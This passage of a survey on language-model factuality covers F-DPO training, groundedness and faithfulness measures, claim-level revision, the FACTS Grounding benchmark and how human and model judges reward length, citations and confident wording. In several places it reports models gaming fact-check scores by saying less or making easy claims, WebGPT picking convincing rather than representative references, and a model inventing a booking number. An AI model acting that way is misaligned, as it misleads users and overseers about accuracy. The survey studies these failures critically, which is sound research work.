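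Subtracting λ makes the model keep learning from the Canberra pair for longer. With λ at 100, the value used in the main experiments, and β at 0.1 for illustration, F-DPO's push towards "Canberra" is about twice as strong as ordinary DPO's when m is zero at the start. By the time m reaches 50, ordinary DPO's push has fallen to about 1% of its starting strength, because the model already strongly favors the right reply. F-DPO's push has hardly changed by then, and it falls to half its starting strength only when m reaches 100.

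Chaduvula and colleagues applied this to an existing collection of preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the replies, with instructions to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable replies as well as false ones. A language model created additional false replies by adding errors to correct answers. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final dataset, 20,000 had one factual and one nonfactual reply.

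They then trained seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, scoring each answer's factuality from 0 to 10. The paper counts a score below 5 as a hallucination. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell the most, from 0.424 to 0.084, but it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 requests.

| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, own test | Helpfulness, own test | Hallucination rate, AlpacaEval | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
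|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.424 | 4.76 | 0.017 | 8.21 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.302 | 5.92 | 0.020 | 8.21 |
| F-DPO | 0.084 | 7.07 | 0.030 | 8.00 |

Better facts may not be the only reason for the fall on the paper's own test. Helpfulness also rose sharply, so the answers probably improved in other ways. The scoring seems to have rewarded refusals too. In one example, a user asked for a guide to breaking into a government agency's encrypted messages. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied and scored 1 for factuality, while the F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Refusing may well be right, but the difference in scores has little to do with factual knowledge.

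Another risk is that F-DPO could train models to fit GPT-4o-mini's particular tendencies, because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ratings on a sample of answers, which suggests that the scores reflect human judgment fairly well. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA provides better evidence because it has fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

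Most of the benefit came from the λ term. On Qwen3-8B, swapping mislabeled pairs reduced ordinary DPO's hallucination rate only from 0.302 to 0.280. Adding the λ term without swapping reduced it to 0.150, and using both reduced it to 0.084. F-DPO did not help every model. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 0.098 before training to 0.116 after F-DPO, though ordinary DPO raised it further, to 0.142.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need fact checks for a further reason. Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can make these models hallucinate more. If a model reaches the right answer through a false statement, training makes everything it wrote more likely, including the false statement. Li and Ng propose checking individual reasoning steps. *KnowRL* (2025), by Baochang Ren and colleagues, similarly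 adds a reward for reasoning whose claims agree with an external knowledge base.

### Scoring well by saying less

A model can improve its score on a fact check without giving people more true information. Suppose one reply makes ten claims, eight of them true, and another makes two claims, both true. The second is more accurate, at 100% against 80%, but gives the user much less information. A model can also raise its score by sticking to claims that are easy to get right. A reply that Thierry Henry is a famous footballer will pass almost any check, but it doesn't help someone who asked when he was born.

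Xilun Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that when they trained reasoning models to write long factual answers, rewarding factual precision alone led to less detailed or less relevant answers. They therefore also rewarded detail and relevance, so that a model could not score well just by leaving out the difficult parts.

Thoppilan and colleagues addressed the same issue in evaluating LaMDA by reporting two rates. *Groundedness* is the share of replies with supported claims, counting only replies that make claims about the world. *Informativeness* is the share of all replies that make supported claims. If 50 of 100 replies make claims and sources support 40 of them, groundedness is 80% and informativeness is 40%. If a more cautious system made claims in only 20 replies and sources supported all 20, its groundedness would be 100%, but its informativeness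 would be only 20%.

Sparrow's 78% support rate also covers only the replies that came with evidence, so it should be read alongside how often Sparrow provided evidence, which was 84% of the time when judges thought it was necessary. An untrained version that could choose whether to search had a support rate of 70%, compared with 61% for a version that always searched. However, the version that could choose provided evidence in only 70% of the cases that needed it, so its higher support rate may be partly due to searching when good evidence was easy to find.

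Keeping human preferences in the reward is another protection, since judges can mark down an answer that is true but useless. Glaese and colleagues also added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison when training the reward model, which helped it learn to penalize off-topic replies, even sound ones. But judges also like detail, which can bring back the long, error-prone answers that the fact check was meant to prevent. FLAME and similar methods therefore reward usefulness and factual accuracy separately.

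Quotations can mislead in ways that these measures don't catch. GopherCite's reward model and judges were given only the quoted passage, so they could not detect whether the rest of the page contradicted it. A model can also cite one striking study and leave out several that failed to reproduce its result. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages WebGPT to choose references that judges will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable and questions more subjective.

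Some true statements also have no suitable quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require a list of every president's occupations. They and Nakano and colleagues suggest *debate* as a possible solution. One model argues for a claim, another looks for evidence against it, and the judge sees both sides. The second model could point out a study that failed to replicate. In the presidents example, its failure to name one who had worked on AI would support the claim.

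## Does a reply written from a source stay faithful to it?

A source makes a reply easier to check only if the reply follows it. Models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia often departed from their source sentence, and Dziri and colleagues investigated whether the problem came from the models or the training conversations. They compared the replies people had written for the dataset with the source sentences those people had chosen, then did the same for replies from trained models. Both sets of replies contained a great deal that the sources did not support.

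### What people added to their sources

Two students with a background in linguistics read 200 of the wizards' replies and sorted them into five categories. The categories follow BEGIN and AIS, two earlier frameworks for judging whether a source supports a reply.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The source supports everything in the reply | The source places dragons in the myths of many cultures, and the wizard repeats this to someone who wonders where dragons come from |
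| Hallucinated | The source does not support the reply | The source describes time-travel stories in general, and the wizard names a favorite Harry Potter film |
| Partly hallucinated | The source supports some of the reply | The source lists the feelings that love covers. The wizard repeats this, but first agrees that romance has been portrayed as impossible acts |
| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts | The wizard asks whether the other person is a fan of hard rock |
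| Uncooperative | The source supports the reply, but the reply doesn't fit the conversation | Someone who can't find a job asks what the wizard does, and the wizard explains the purpose of marketing |

The two students labeled 19.7% of the replies as hallucinated and another 42.3% as partly hallucinated, or 62% in total. They labeled 24.1% as entailed and 8.5% as uncooperative. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement). Four paid workers then labeled 4,000 replies and found a higher total of hallucinated and partly hallucinated replies, 74.4%, though they agreed with one another somewhat less, with a kappa of 0.75.

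The 62% of replies counted as hallucinations were not necessarily false. About half were what Dziri and colleagues call disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences, such as the wizard's remark about not being a strong swimmer. Many others stated facts missing from the source, and the students did not check whether those facts were true. The standard was also strict. A wizard could read about 61 sentences, but the students compared the reply only with the one the wizard had clicked, which averaged 27 words. A reply that added a correct date from the next sentence would have counted as a hallucination.

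The rates were similar for the film conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected (66.5%) and for Topical-Chat (63.9%). Contributors to all three datasets were asked to hold a conversation, and people bring their own views and experiences to conversations. This makes their replies pleasant to read but poor examples for a model that should keep to its source.

### What the models added

Dziri and colleagues trained three models on these conversations. GPT-2, a general language model, processed the source and the conversation as one text. DoHA, which is based on BART, processed them separately. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues designed the third, CTRL, to produce more faithful replies. The same two students judged 200 replies from each model. The table gives the results for Wizard of Wikipedia.

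| Writer | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total | Entailed | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 strayed from its source considerably more often than the people whose replies it was trained on. DoHA's total was also higher than theirs, but with 200 replies from each, that difference could be due to chance. When a user asked what the chatbot thought about cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and had been doing photography for over 15 years, which could be true only if a human wizard had written it.

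Dziri and colleagues conclude that the training conversations and the models both contribute to unfaithful replies. They suggest, but did not test, several reasons why a model might be less faithful than its training data. One is that a model may build on an unsupported phrase it has already written. Another is that the software chooses words partly at random, so it sometimes picks less likely words even when the model gives the faithful reply the highest probability.

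### The cost of staying close to the source

CTRL uses *control tokens*, which are labels in the model's input that describe the kind of reply it should write. Before training, a program labels every human reply for properties such as whether it avoids words like "I" and how closely it follows the source. During training, the model learns what sort of reply goes with each label. When the chatbot is in use, the software always supplies the labels for impersonal, well-supported replies. Developers can therefore train on existing conversations without discarding or rewriting unfaithful replies.

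The labels worked, in that CTRL's total of 36% was less than half of GPT-2's. But 42% of CTRL's replies were uncooperative, mostly because they copied large parts of the source without adapting them to the conversation. When asked what it thought about cinematography, CTRL answered "You're right" and then repeated almost the whole source sentence, including the part about electromagnetic radiation and image sensors. But the students counted this reply as entailed rather than uncooperative. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of people's.

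CTRL's remaining hallucinations may also be more serious than the human ones. Avoiding "I" removes most opinions and personal stories, so those left were mainly unsupported statements of fact, which can mislead a user more than a remark about enjoying a film. On the other two datasets, CTRL's total hallucination rate was lower than GPT-2's but slightly higher than that of the human replies (67.0% against 66.5% for the film conversations, and 65.2% against 63.9% for Topical-Chat).

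Part of the conflict between faithfulness and conversation comes from how faithfulness is defined. If every sentence needs support from the source, sympathizing with someone who has lost a job counts as hallucination. Shuster and colleagues avoided this by counting only false or muddled content as hallucination. A stricter rule for facts and a looser one for small talk would let a chatbot be sociable, though it would still need to avoid inventing facts about itself, such as a career in photography.

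*FaithDial* (Dziri et al., 2022) addresses the problem in the training data. Workers edited the hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia so that the source supported them, while trying to keep the conversation engaging. A classifier trained on the edited data to recognize unfaithful replies scored 12.8 F1 points higher on BEGIN than classifiers trained on earlier datasets about dialogue coherence. Human raters also found replies from models trained on FaithDial more cooperative and engaging. However, a model trained on these better examples can still copy its source. The model that recited a definition of accounting was trained on FaithDial first, then rewarded for staying close to the source.

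### Correcting a reply after writing it

Developers can also leave the model as it is and correct its replies. *Neural Path Hunter* (2021) does this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as people, films and places. One component masks the names in a reply that seem hallucinated. Another uses the surrounding words to search the nearby part of the graph for a name that fits. If a chatbot credits a film to the wrong director, the method can replace the director's name and keep the rest of the sentence. It is less suited to errors that can't be fixed by replacing a name, such as a wrong explanation.

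Chen, Gan and Purver (2026), in *Fine-Refine*, check every claim. Their method takes a finished reply and works through these steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into atomic claims, about eight on average.
2. For each claim, a search system finds four Wikipedia passages, using both the claim and the conversation as its query.
3. The language model reasons about the passages and labels the claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence.
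4. GPT-2 scores how fluent each claim is.
5. The language model rewrites the reply using the labels and scores, and the whole process repeats, three times in the main tests.

In one example, a user asked for teams in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, the football championship of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The reply named Bahia, Cuiabá and Esporte Clube Bahia. The search returned a page that places Cuiabá's club in a different state, Mato Grosso, and the revised reply left Cuiabá out. The revised reply also dropped Esporte Clube Bahia, which is the full name of the club Bahia.

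The largest improvement was for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on questions from a dataset called HybriDialogue. Its fact score rose by 7.63 points, from 73.22 to 80.85. This score is the share of supported claims among those that the evidence could settle, and it leaves out all the others. Before revision, the evidence could not settle 54.3% of the claims. Afterwards it could not settle 48.4%. Taken together, these figures imply the following:

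| Of every 100 claims | Before | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 42 |
| Refuted | 12 | 10 |
| Undecided | 54 | 48 |

Revision therefore did more to add supported claims than to remove refuted ones, and nearly half of the claims remained unchecked. The first round produced most of the gain in the fact score, raising it to 79.39. That makes the later rounds hard to justify, since each one requires another search and check for every claim.

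Checking claims separately helped. Chen and colleagues compared Fine-Refine with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites a whole reply at once, and gave both methods the same evidence. Self-Refine raised Qwen3-8B's score only to 75.66 and increased the share of undecided claims to 62%. But Fine-Refine's gains varied. The score rose by about six points with Llama-3.1-8B on HybriDialogue, but only from 86.79 to 86.81 with Mistral-7B on a dataset about films and books.

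Revised replies usually sounded slightly less natural. On HybriDialogue, a language model rated the naturalness of Mistral-7B's replies at 2.95 before revision and 2.78 after. Chen and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in exchange for fewer factual errors. The loss is smaller than CTRL's, but these models were much better at conversation than GPT-2 to begin with.

### A report of zero hallucination

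Pandya's *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports a much larger improvement, to a hallucination rate of 0.0%. Pandya trained six models with between 250 million and 7 billion parameters to cite numbered passages in English and Hindi. The models first practised translation and then imitated replies that began with phrases like "According to" and a passage number. Of the three models from Google's Flan-T5 family, two reached zero as soon as they had learned to cite in English. The third produced only empty replies at that stage but reached zero after training in both languages. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct citations and consistency with the source, made almost no difference to any of the six models.

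Pandya defines the hallucination rate as the share of replies with unsupported claims, according to an automatic classifier. Several other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with this definition:

- The smallest model, Flan-T5-Base, had a rate of only 0.5% before any of the training. Its English replies at that point usually had the right citation but very few words in common with the reference replies, so it may have written little besides the citation.
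- A separate score for factual consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, ended at about 0.1 for all three Flan-T5 models. If the sources supported everything these models wrote, that score should have been far higher, unless the classifier behind it works badly on replies of this kind.
- Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B had a rate of 0.0% in English while citing nothing at all. Pandya suggests that it avoided specific claims. But in one of the paper's examples it confirmed a restaurant booking with the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, when the correct one was ENOALFAV.

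A hallucination rate should count errors like the made-up booking number. The reported rate may miss them if it resembles the "hallucination penalty" used in the reinforcement learning stage, which applies to citations of passages that don't exist, such as a fifth passage when the model received only four. A model that cites nothing would then always score zero, and the result would show only that the models learned to cite within the range of available numbers, not that they stopped hallucinating. Pandya notes that the study had no human evaluation, which might have given different results.

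In the study's most informative test, Pandya checked whether the citations depend on the sources by removing the cited passage from the input and recording how often the citation disappeared from the reply. For two of the Flan-T5 models, it disappeared about 90% of the time. For Mistral-7B, it disappeared 77% of the time before training and never after it, although the trained model usually cited the right passages on the full test. Mistral had apparently learned where a citation normally goes and which number it normally has.

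Pandya sees the same failure in Gemma-2-2B, which also scored zero on this test, and suggests that it is typical of models like these, in which one network both reads the input and writes the reply. The evidence for that is weak. Gemma had stopped citing altogether on the 100 test examples, so it had no citations that could disappear. LLaMA has the same basic design, but after training in both languages, 72% of its citations disappeared when the source was removed. Mistral's result still matters, because a citation that remains after its source is removed doesn't show where the claim came from.

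### Current models and long documents

Newer models are much larger, and people often give them a whole report instead of a sentence. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), tests this situation. Each task gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary. The topics include medicine, law and finance.

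Language models judge the answers. An answer fails if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if it doesn't properly address the request. Under the second rule, an answer can fail for being too vague even if it is faithful. For example, a summary of a wind energy report would fail if it said only that wind is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too".

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave the results for 15 models under a second version of the benchmark, which has the same tasks but newer judges. These are some of the scores:

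| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the benchmark with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. The top score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, but that version used different judges, so the lower scores since then do not mean that models have become less faithful.

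A system can have a pass rate of about 70% even when nearly all of its individual claims are faithful. If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being faithful, the whole answer passes only 67% of the time. The per-claim rate matters more to someone who relies on a single sentence from a summary, while the whole-answer rate matters more to someone who forwards the summary to a client.

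The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 human-labeled answers, 252 of them faithful. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 unfaithful answers and wrongly rejected 42 faithful ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores. If their error rates were the same on the benchmark, a model that was always faithful would score only about 78%, so GPT-5.2's 76% could be close to the maximum.

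At those rates, however, a model that addressed every request but was never faithful to the document would still score about 42%, and o3 and o4-mini scored lower. Either these two often failed to address the request, or the judges are stricter with some models' answers than with others. The benchmark is therefore better for separating strong models from weak ones than for measuring how often a model departs from a document.

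### When the source and the model disagree

FACTS Grounding does not record whether an unsupported claim came from misreading the document or from something the model learned in training. The second kind of error can be hard for a reader to notice, because the added claim may be true and relevant. For example, a lawyer who asks what a particular court concluded, according to one document, does not want a correct account of what other courts have said since.

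Earlier experiments found that both the training text and the source a model is given can influence its answers. Familiar statements from the training text could sway models asked to judge what a premise implied, while Lewis and colleagues' system mostly answered from whichever copy of Wikipedia it could search.

When a source and a model's memory disagree, whether the model should follow the source depends on which is more often right. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions, and the source is right on 70, the memory is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. A model that always follows the source gets 70 right, and one that always relies on its memory gets 20. Choosing between them at random gives something in between. To get more than 70 right, the model would have to recognize some cases where the source is wrong without rejecting too many sources that are right.

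Whether a source should override a model's memory depends on the source. A hospital's current dosing guide nearly always should, but an anonymous web page about the shape of the Earth should not. Instructions like those in FACTS Grounding require the model to use the document regardless. That makes sense for summarizing a contract, where the user wants to know what the contract says. If a user wants to know what is true, a better reply would give the source's answer and mention the conflict. In the museum example, the chatbot could say that the 2023 leaflet lists closing time as five o'clock but that the museum may now close at four.

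### Repeating a source that is wrong

A perfectly faithful model repeats every error in its source. Shuster and colleagues' system named Thierry Henry as the current manager of Monaco because its copy of Wikipedia listed him as such, and GopherCite relied on an advertising slogan to describe the effects of Red Bull. Training the models to be more faithful would not have prevented either mistake and could make such mistakes more common, since it discourages them from using information from outside the source.

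An accurate source can also cause errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, point out that noise in the knowledge a system receives may lead to hallucination. For instance, a page about the wrong footballer may be accurate and still supply a wrong birthplace. They studied this effect using counterfactual analysis, examining how a reply would have differed under other conditions. Their remedy makes more use of the relation between the conversation and the knowledge, and reduced hallucination without making the dialogue worse in other respects.

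Supporters of grounding can reply that a named source at least helps readers find the error. If the museum's chatbot gives five o'clock as the closing time and cites a leaflet from 2023, a visitor can see that the information is old and look for something newer. The visitor couldn't tell this if the chatbot gave the same answer from its weights. If someone complains about the closing time, museum staff can also trace the error to the leaflet and replace it.

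A reader who opens the cited passage can see whether it supports the claim, even if the citation did not influence the reply, as with Mistral-7B. But the reader has to open the passage, and doing so shows only whether the reply is faithful to it. To discover that a faithful reply is false, the reader needs some reason to doubt the source, such as an old date or a second source that disagrees.

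## Do human judges prefer the more accurate answer?

Preference-based training depends on judges who reward accuracy, but a vote does not show why a judge preferred one reply. The judge may have noticed an error in the other reply, or may have liked the chosen one because it was longer, sounded more confident and had more links. Researchers have tried to separate these reasons by analyzing large collections of votes and by running experiments that change one feature of a reply at a time.

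### What users vote for

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) opened a public website where people sent a request to two anonymous chatbots with web search, then voted for the reply they preferred. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the requests were simple factual lookups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations and analysis.

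To find out which features went with winning, they extended the Bradley–Terry model that reward models use:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big).$$

Here s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the overall strengths of the two chatbots, x<sub>k</sub> is the difference between their replies in some feature, such as length, and β<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that feature. Longer replies did better (β = 0.334), and so did replies with more citations (β = 0.209).

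Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model split replies into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of about 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of about 0.27. If two chatbots are equally strong, a reply that leads by one unit on the normalized scale for irrelevant citations has a σ(0.27), or about 57%, chance of winning. The same lead in supporting citations also gives about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

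Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A longer, fuller answer has room for more citations of every kind, so people may have voted for the fullness rather than the citations. The check of whether cited pages supported the claims also covered only about 800 conversations, and for some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim differed from the page too subtly for most users to notice.

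Users were slightly less likely to prefer a reply that cited Wikipedia (β = −0.071). This doesn't necessarily mean that they care little about reliable sources, because some of these votes had a sensible reason. For example, one user who asked about sports news preferred a reply that cited a news outlet's more current report over one that cited Wikipedia.

Users preferred chatbots that could search when they wanted to look up facts. Miroyan and colleagues compared a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without search against chatbots with search. The version without search won 90 votes and lost 126, with 99 ties, and it did worst on factual lookups. A second test makes it less likely that users simply disliked seeing no citations. On a companion site for general chat, they compared Gemini with and without search and hid the citations. Users had no clear preference over all requests, but on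 factual lookups they preferred the version that had searched.

People can therefore recognize some of the benefit of searching just by reading the replies. Miroyan and colleagues attribute the preference to the replies' precise dates, names and statistics, but nobody checked whether those details were true.

### What researchers vote for

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. Both chatbots received the same 30 passages from papers, and software removed bold type and bullet points so that formatting would not sway the vote. The table compares the two sites' coefficients and gives the chance of winning that each implies for a one-unit lead.

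| Feature | Search Arena | Chance of winning | SciArena | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% | −0.154 | 46% |

Unlike Search Arena's users, SciArena's voters favored citations that supported the reply and marked down those that did not. They also cared much less about length and the number of citations. SciArena's last coefficient also covers contradicting citations.

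Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, along with 169 from ResearchQA, a dataset in which people with or studying for PhDs judged answers to research questions. Both groups had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

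where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and four citations to the same paper score 0.

The researchers preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in variety raised a reply's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects were larger in ResearchQA, where variety raised the chance by 11.7 points and number lowered it by 6.5. ResearchQA's judges also imposed a 10.1-point penalty on replies whose citations did not match the list of references at the end.

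Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found a slight preference for more citations in much the same data, probably because the two analyses held different things constant. If two replies are equally long and their citations equally varied, the one with more citations mostly cites the same papers again. Hou and colleagues therefore seem to have measured a dislike of repetition more than a dislike of citations.

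Expertise probably explains much of the contrast between the two sites. A researcher may remember that a well-known paper does not show what a reply claims, while someone asking about an unfamiliar subject has nothing to compare the claim with. Access to the sources cannot be the whole explanation, because Search Arena's users could also have opened the cited pages. It is also unclear how often the researchers opened the papers. Anyone can spot repeated citations or a mismatched reference list by reading only the reply, so only the result on supporting citations suggests that the researchers judged whether the evidence was good.

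Experts also tend to prefer longer replies. In ResearchQA, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised a reply's chance of winning by 21.4 points, the largest effect in the study. But every comparison was between the same two chatbots, so if one wrote both longer and better replies, the apparent effect of length could be due to the difference in quality.

### What a citation does to trust

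Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They randomly chose who saw reference links and whether those links were valid. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree.

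*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant citations, while others saw citations chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

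The participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. They trusted those answers less, though they may have looked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues found a penalty for bad links, while Li and Aral found none. This may be because a link about a different subject is easy to spot once its address appears, whereas an invented link on the right subject looks normal until someone opens it.

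These experiments make it more plausible that irrelevant citations helped answers win votes on Search Arena, rather than just happening to appear in fuller answers. But the experiments measured trust in single answers, and a person comparing two answers may notice more.

### Confident wording and friendly wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers look for ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. Another group gave each text an overall score. False statements lowered the scores, but refusing a reasonable request lowered them much more. Training on such scores would therefore encourage models to guess.

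They then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for errors again, and the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
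| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts of each kind, so the assertive texts may not have been less accurate than those written without special instructions. But the gap between how many errors the crowdworkers and the researchers found is too wide to be due to chance. In the texts written without special instructions, the crowdworkers probably caught no more than about a fifth of the errors. At that rate, a model would gain points by always guessing, even if it lost three points for each detected error.

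The cautious texts were more accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but they received the lowest overall scores. Across all the texts, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality ratings, though Hosking and colleagues note that good writing may come across as assertive. Raters also preferred longer texts, until the texts became repetitive.

Confidence labels affect trust differently from confident wording. Li and Aral colored parts of some answers to show how sure the system was. The coloring lowered trust, and lowered it more when it marked only doubtful passages than when it marked confident ones too. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants saw correct and incorrect answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Their trust fell by 0.566 after answers labeled high-confidence and by 0.412 after answers labeled low-confidence, a difference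 of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A chatbot that labels its uncertainty may therefore win less approval than one that simply sounds sure.

A chatbot's warmth can also affect whether people accept its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Half had a neutral chatbot, while the others got the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm version roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. It raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more agreeable in general, which does harm when the chatbot is wrong.

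### When language models do the judging

Developers often use language models in place of human judges. Zhao and colleagues tested how well this works on 2,000 votes from SciArena. The best model, OpenAI's o3, picked the same reply as the human voter 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a separate sample, two experts with similar backgrounds agreed 82% of the time.

Hou and colleagues examined where four such judges differed from people. None could open the cited papers. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raised a SciArena reply's chance of winning, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

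| Judge | More varied citations | More citations | Longer reply | More content the other reply lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

Three of the four models strongly favored longer replies, but the researchers did not. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge replies, had no such bias, but it penalized extra citations far more heavily than people did. All four gave new content more weight than people did, whether or not it was true. A developer who switched judges could therefore end up rewarding quite different replies.

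The models also missed a fault that people caught in ResearchQA, where none of them significantly penalized replies whose citations and reference lists did not match. But the judges' preference for a reply fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points when Hou and colleagues put false years in its reference list or shuffled the words in the listed titles. Every judge reacted more to a wrong year in the past than to one in the future, although a future year is the more obvious mistake. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong papers, lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points.

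### Teaching models where people want citations

If citations influence people's choices so much, developers may want to train chatbots to cite in the way people prefer. Ando and Harada (2026) tested part of this idea in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. People chose medical statements most often, including 75.9% of the time when the other sentence was vaguely worded.

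The strongest of 11 language models made the same choice as people about 60% of the time. Most models too often picked sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed", presumably because that label was so common in their training data. They picked sentences with numbers less often than people did, although a wrong number is easy to miss and can matter a lot.

Ando and Harada then used DPO to train five models on half of the choices and tested them on the rest. Each model's agreement with people improved by an average of 5.76% relative to its starting level. The smallest model, Llama 1B, gained 11.8%, rising from about chance to roughly 56%. Llama 70B and Mistral Small got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences between people, which no model could learn to remove.

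This kind of training could help readers see which claims are worth checking, by teaching a chatbot to cite a source for a drug dose but not for a pleasantry. But the data record only where people want a citation, not whether it supports the sentence, so a model could fit the data perfectly and still attach an irrelevant page to every medical claim. Developers would need a separate reward for citations that support their claims, like the one that GopherCite's judges provided.

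### When approval follows accuracy

To detect errors, judges need time, some knowledge of the subject and a source that settles the question. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could have had at most two of these. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of texts at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically had less than three minutes to look for several kinds of error in both texts.

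Crowdworkers who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had only rated quality. Asking judges to check the facts before they vote is therefore a simple way to make their votes more informative, though it does not help with errors they cannot find.

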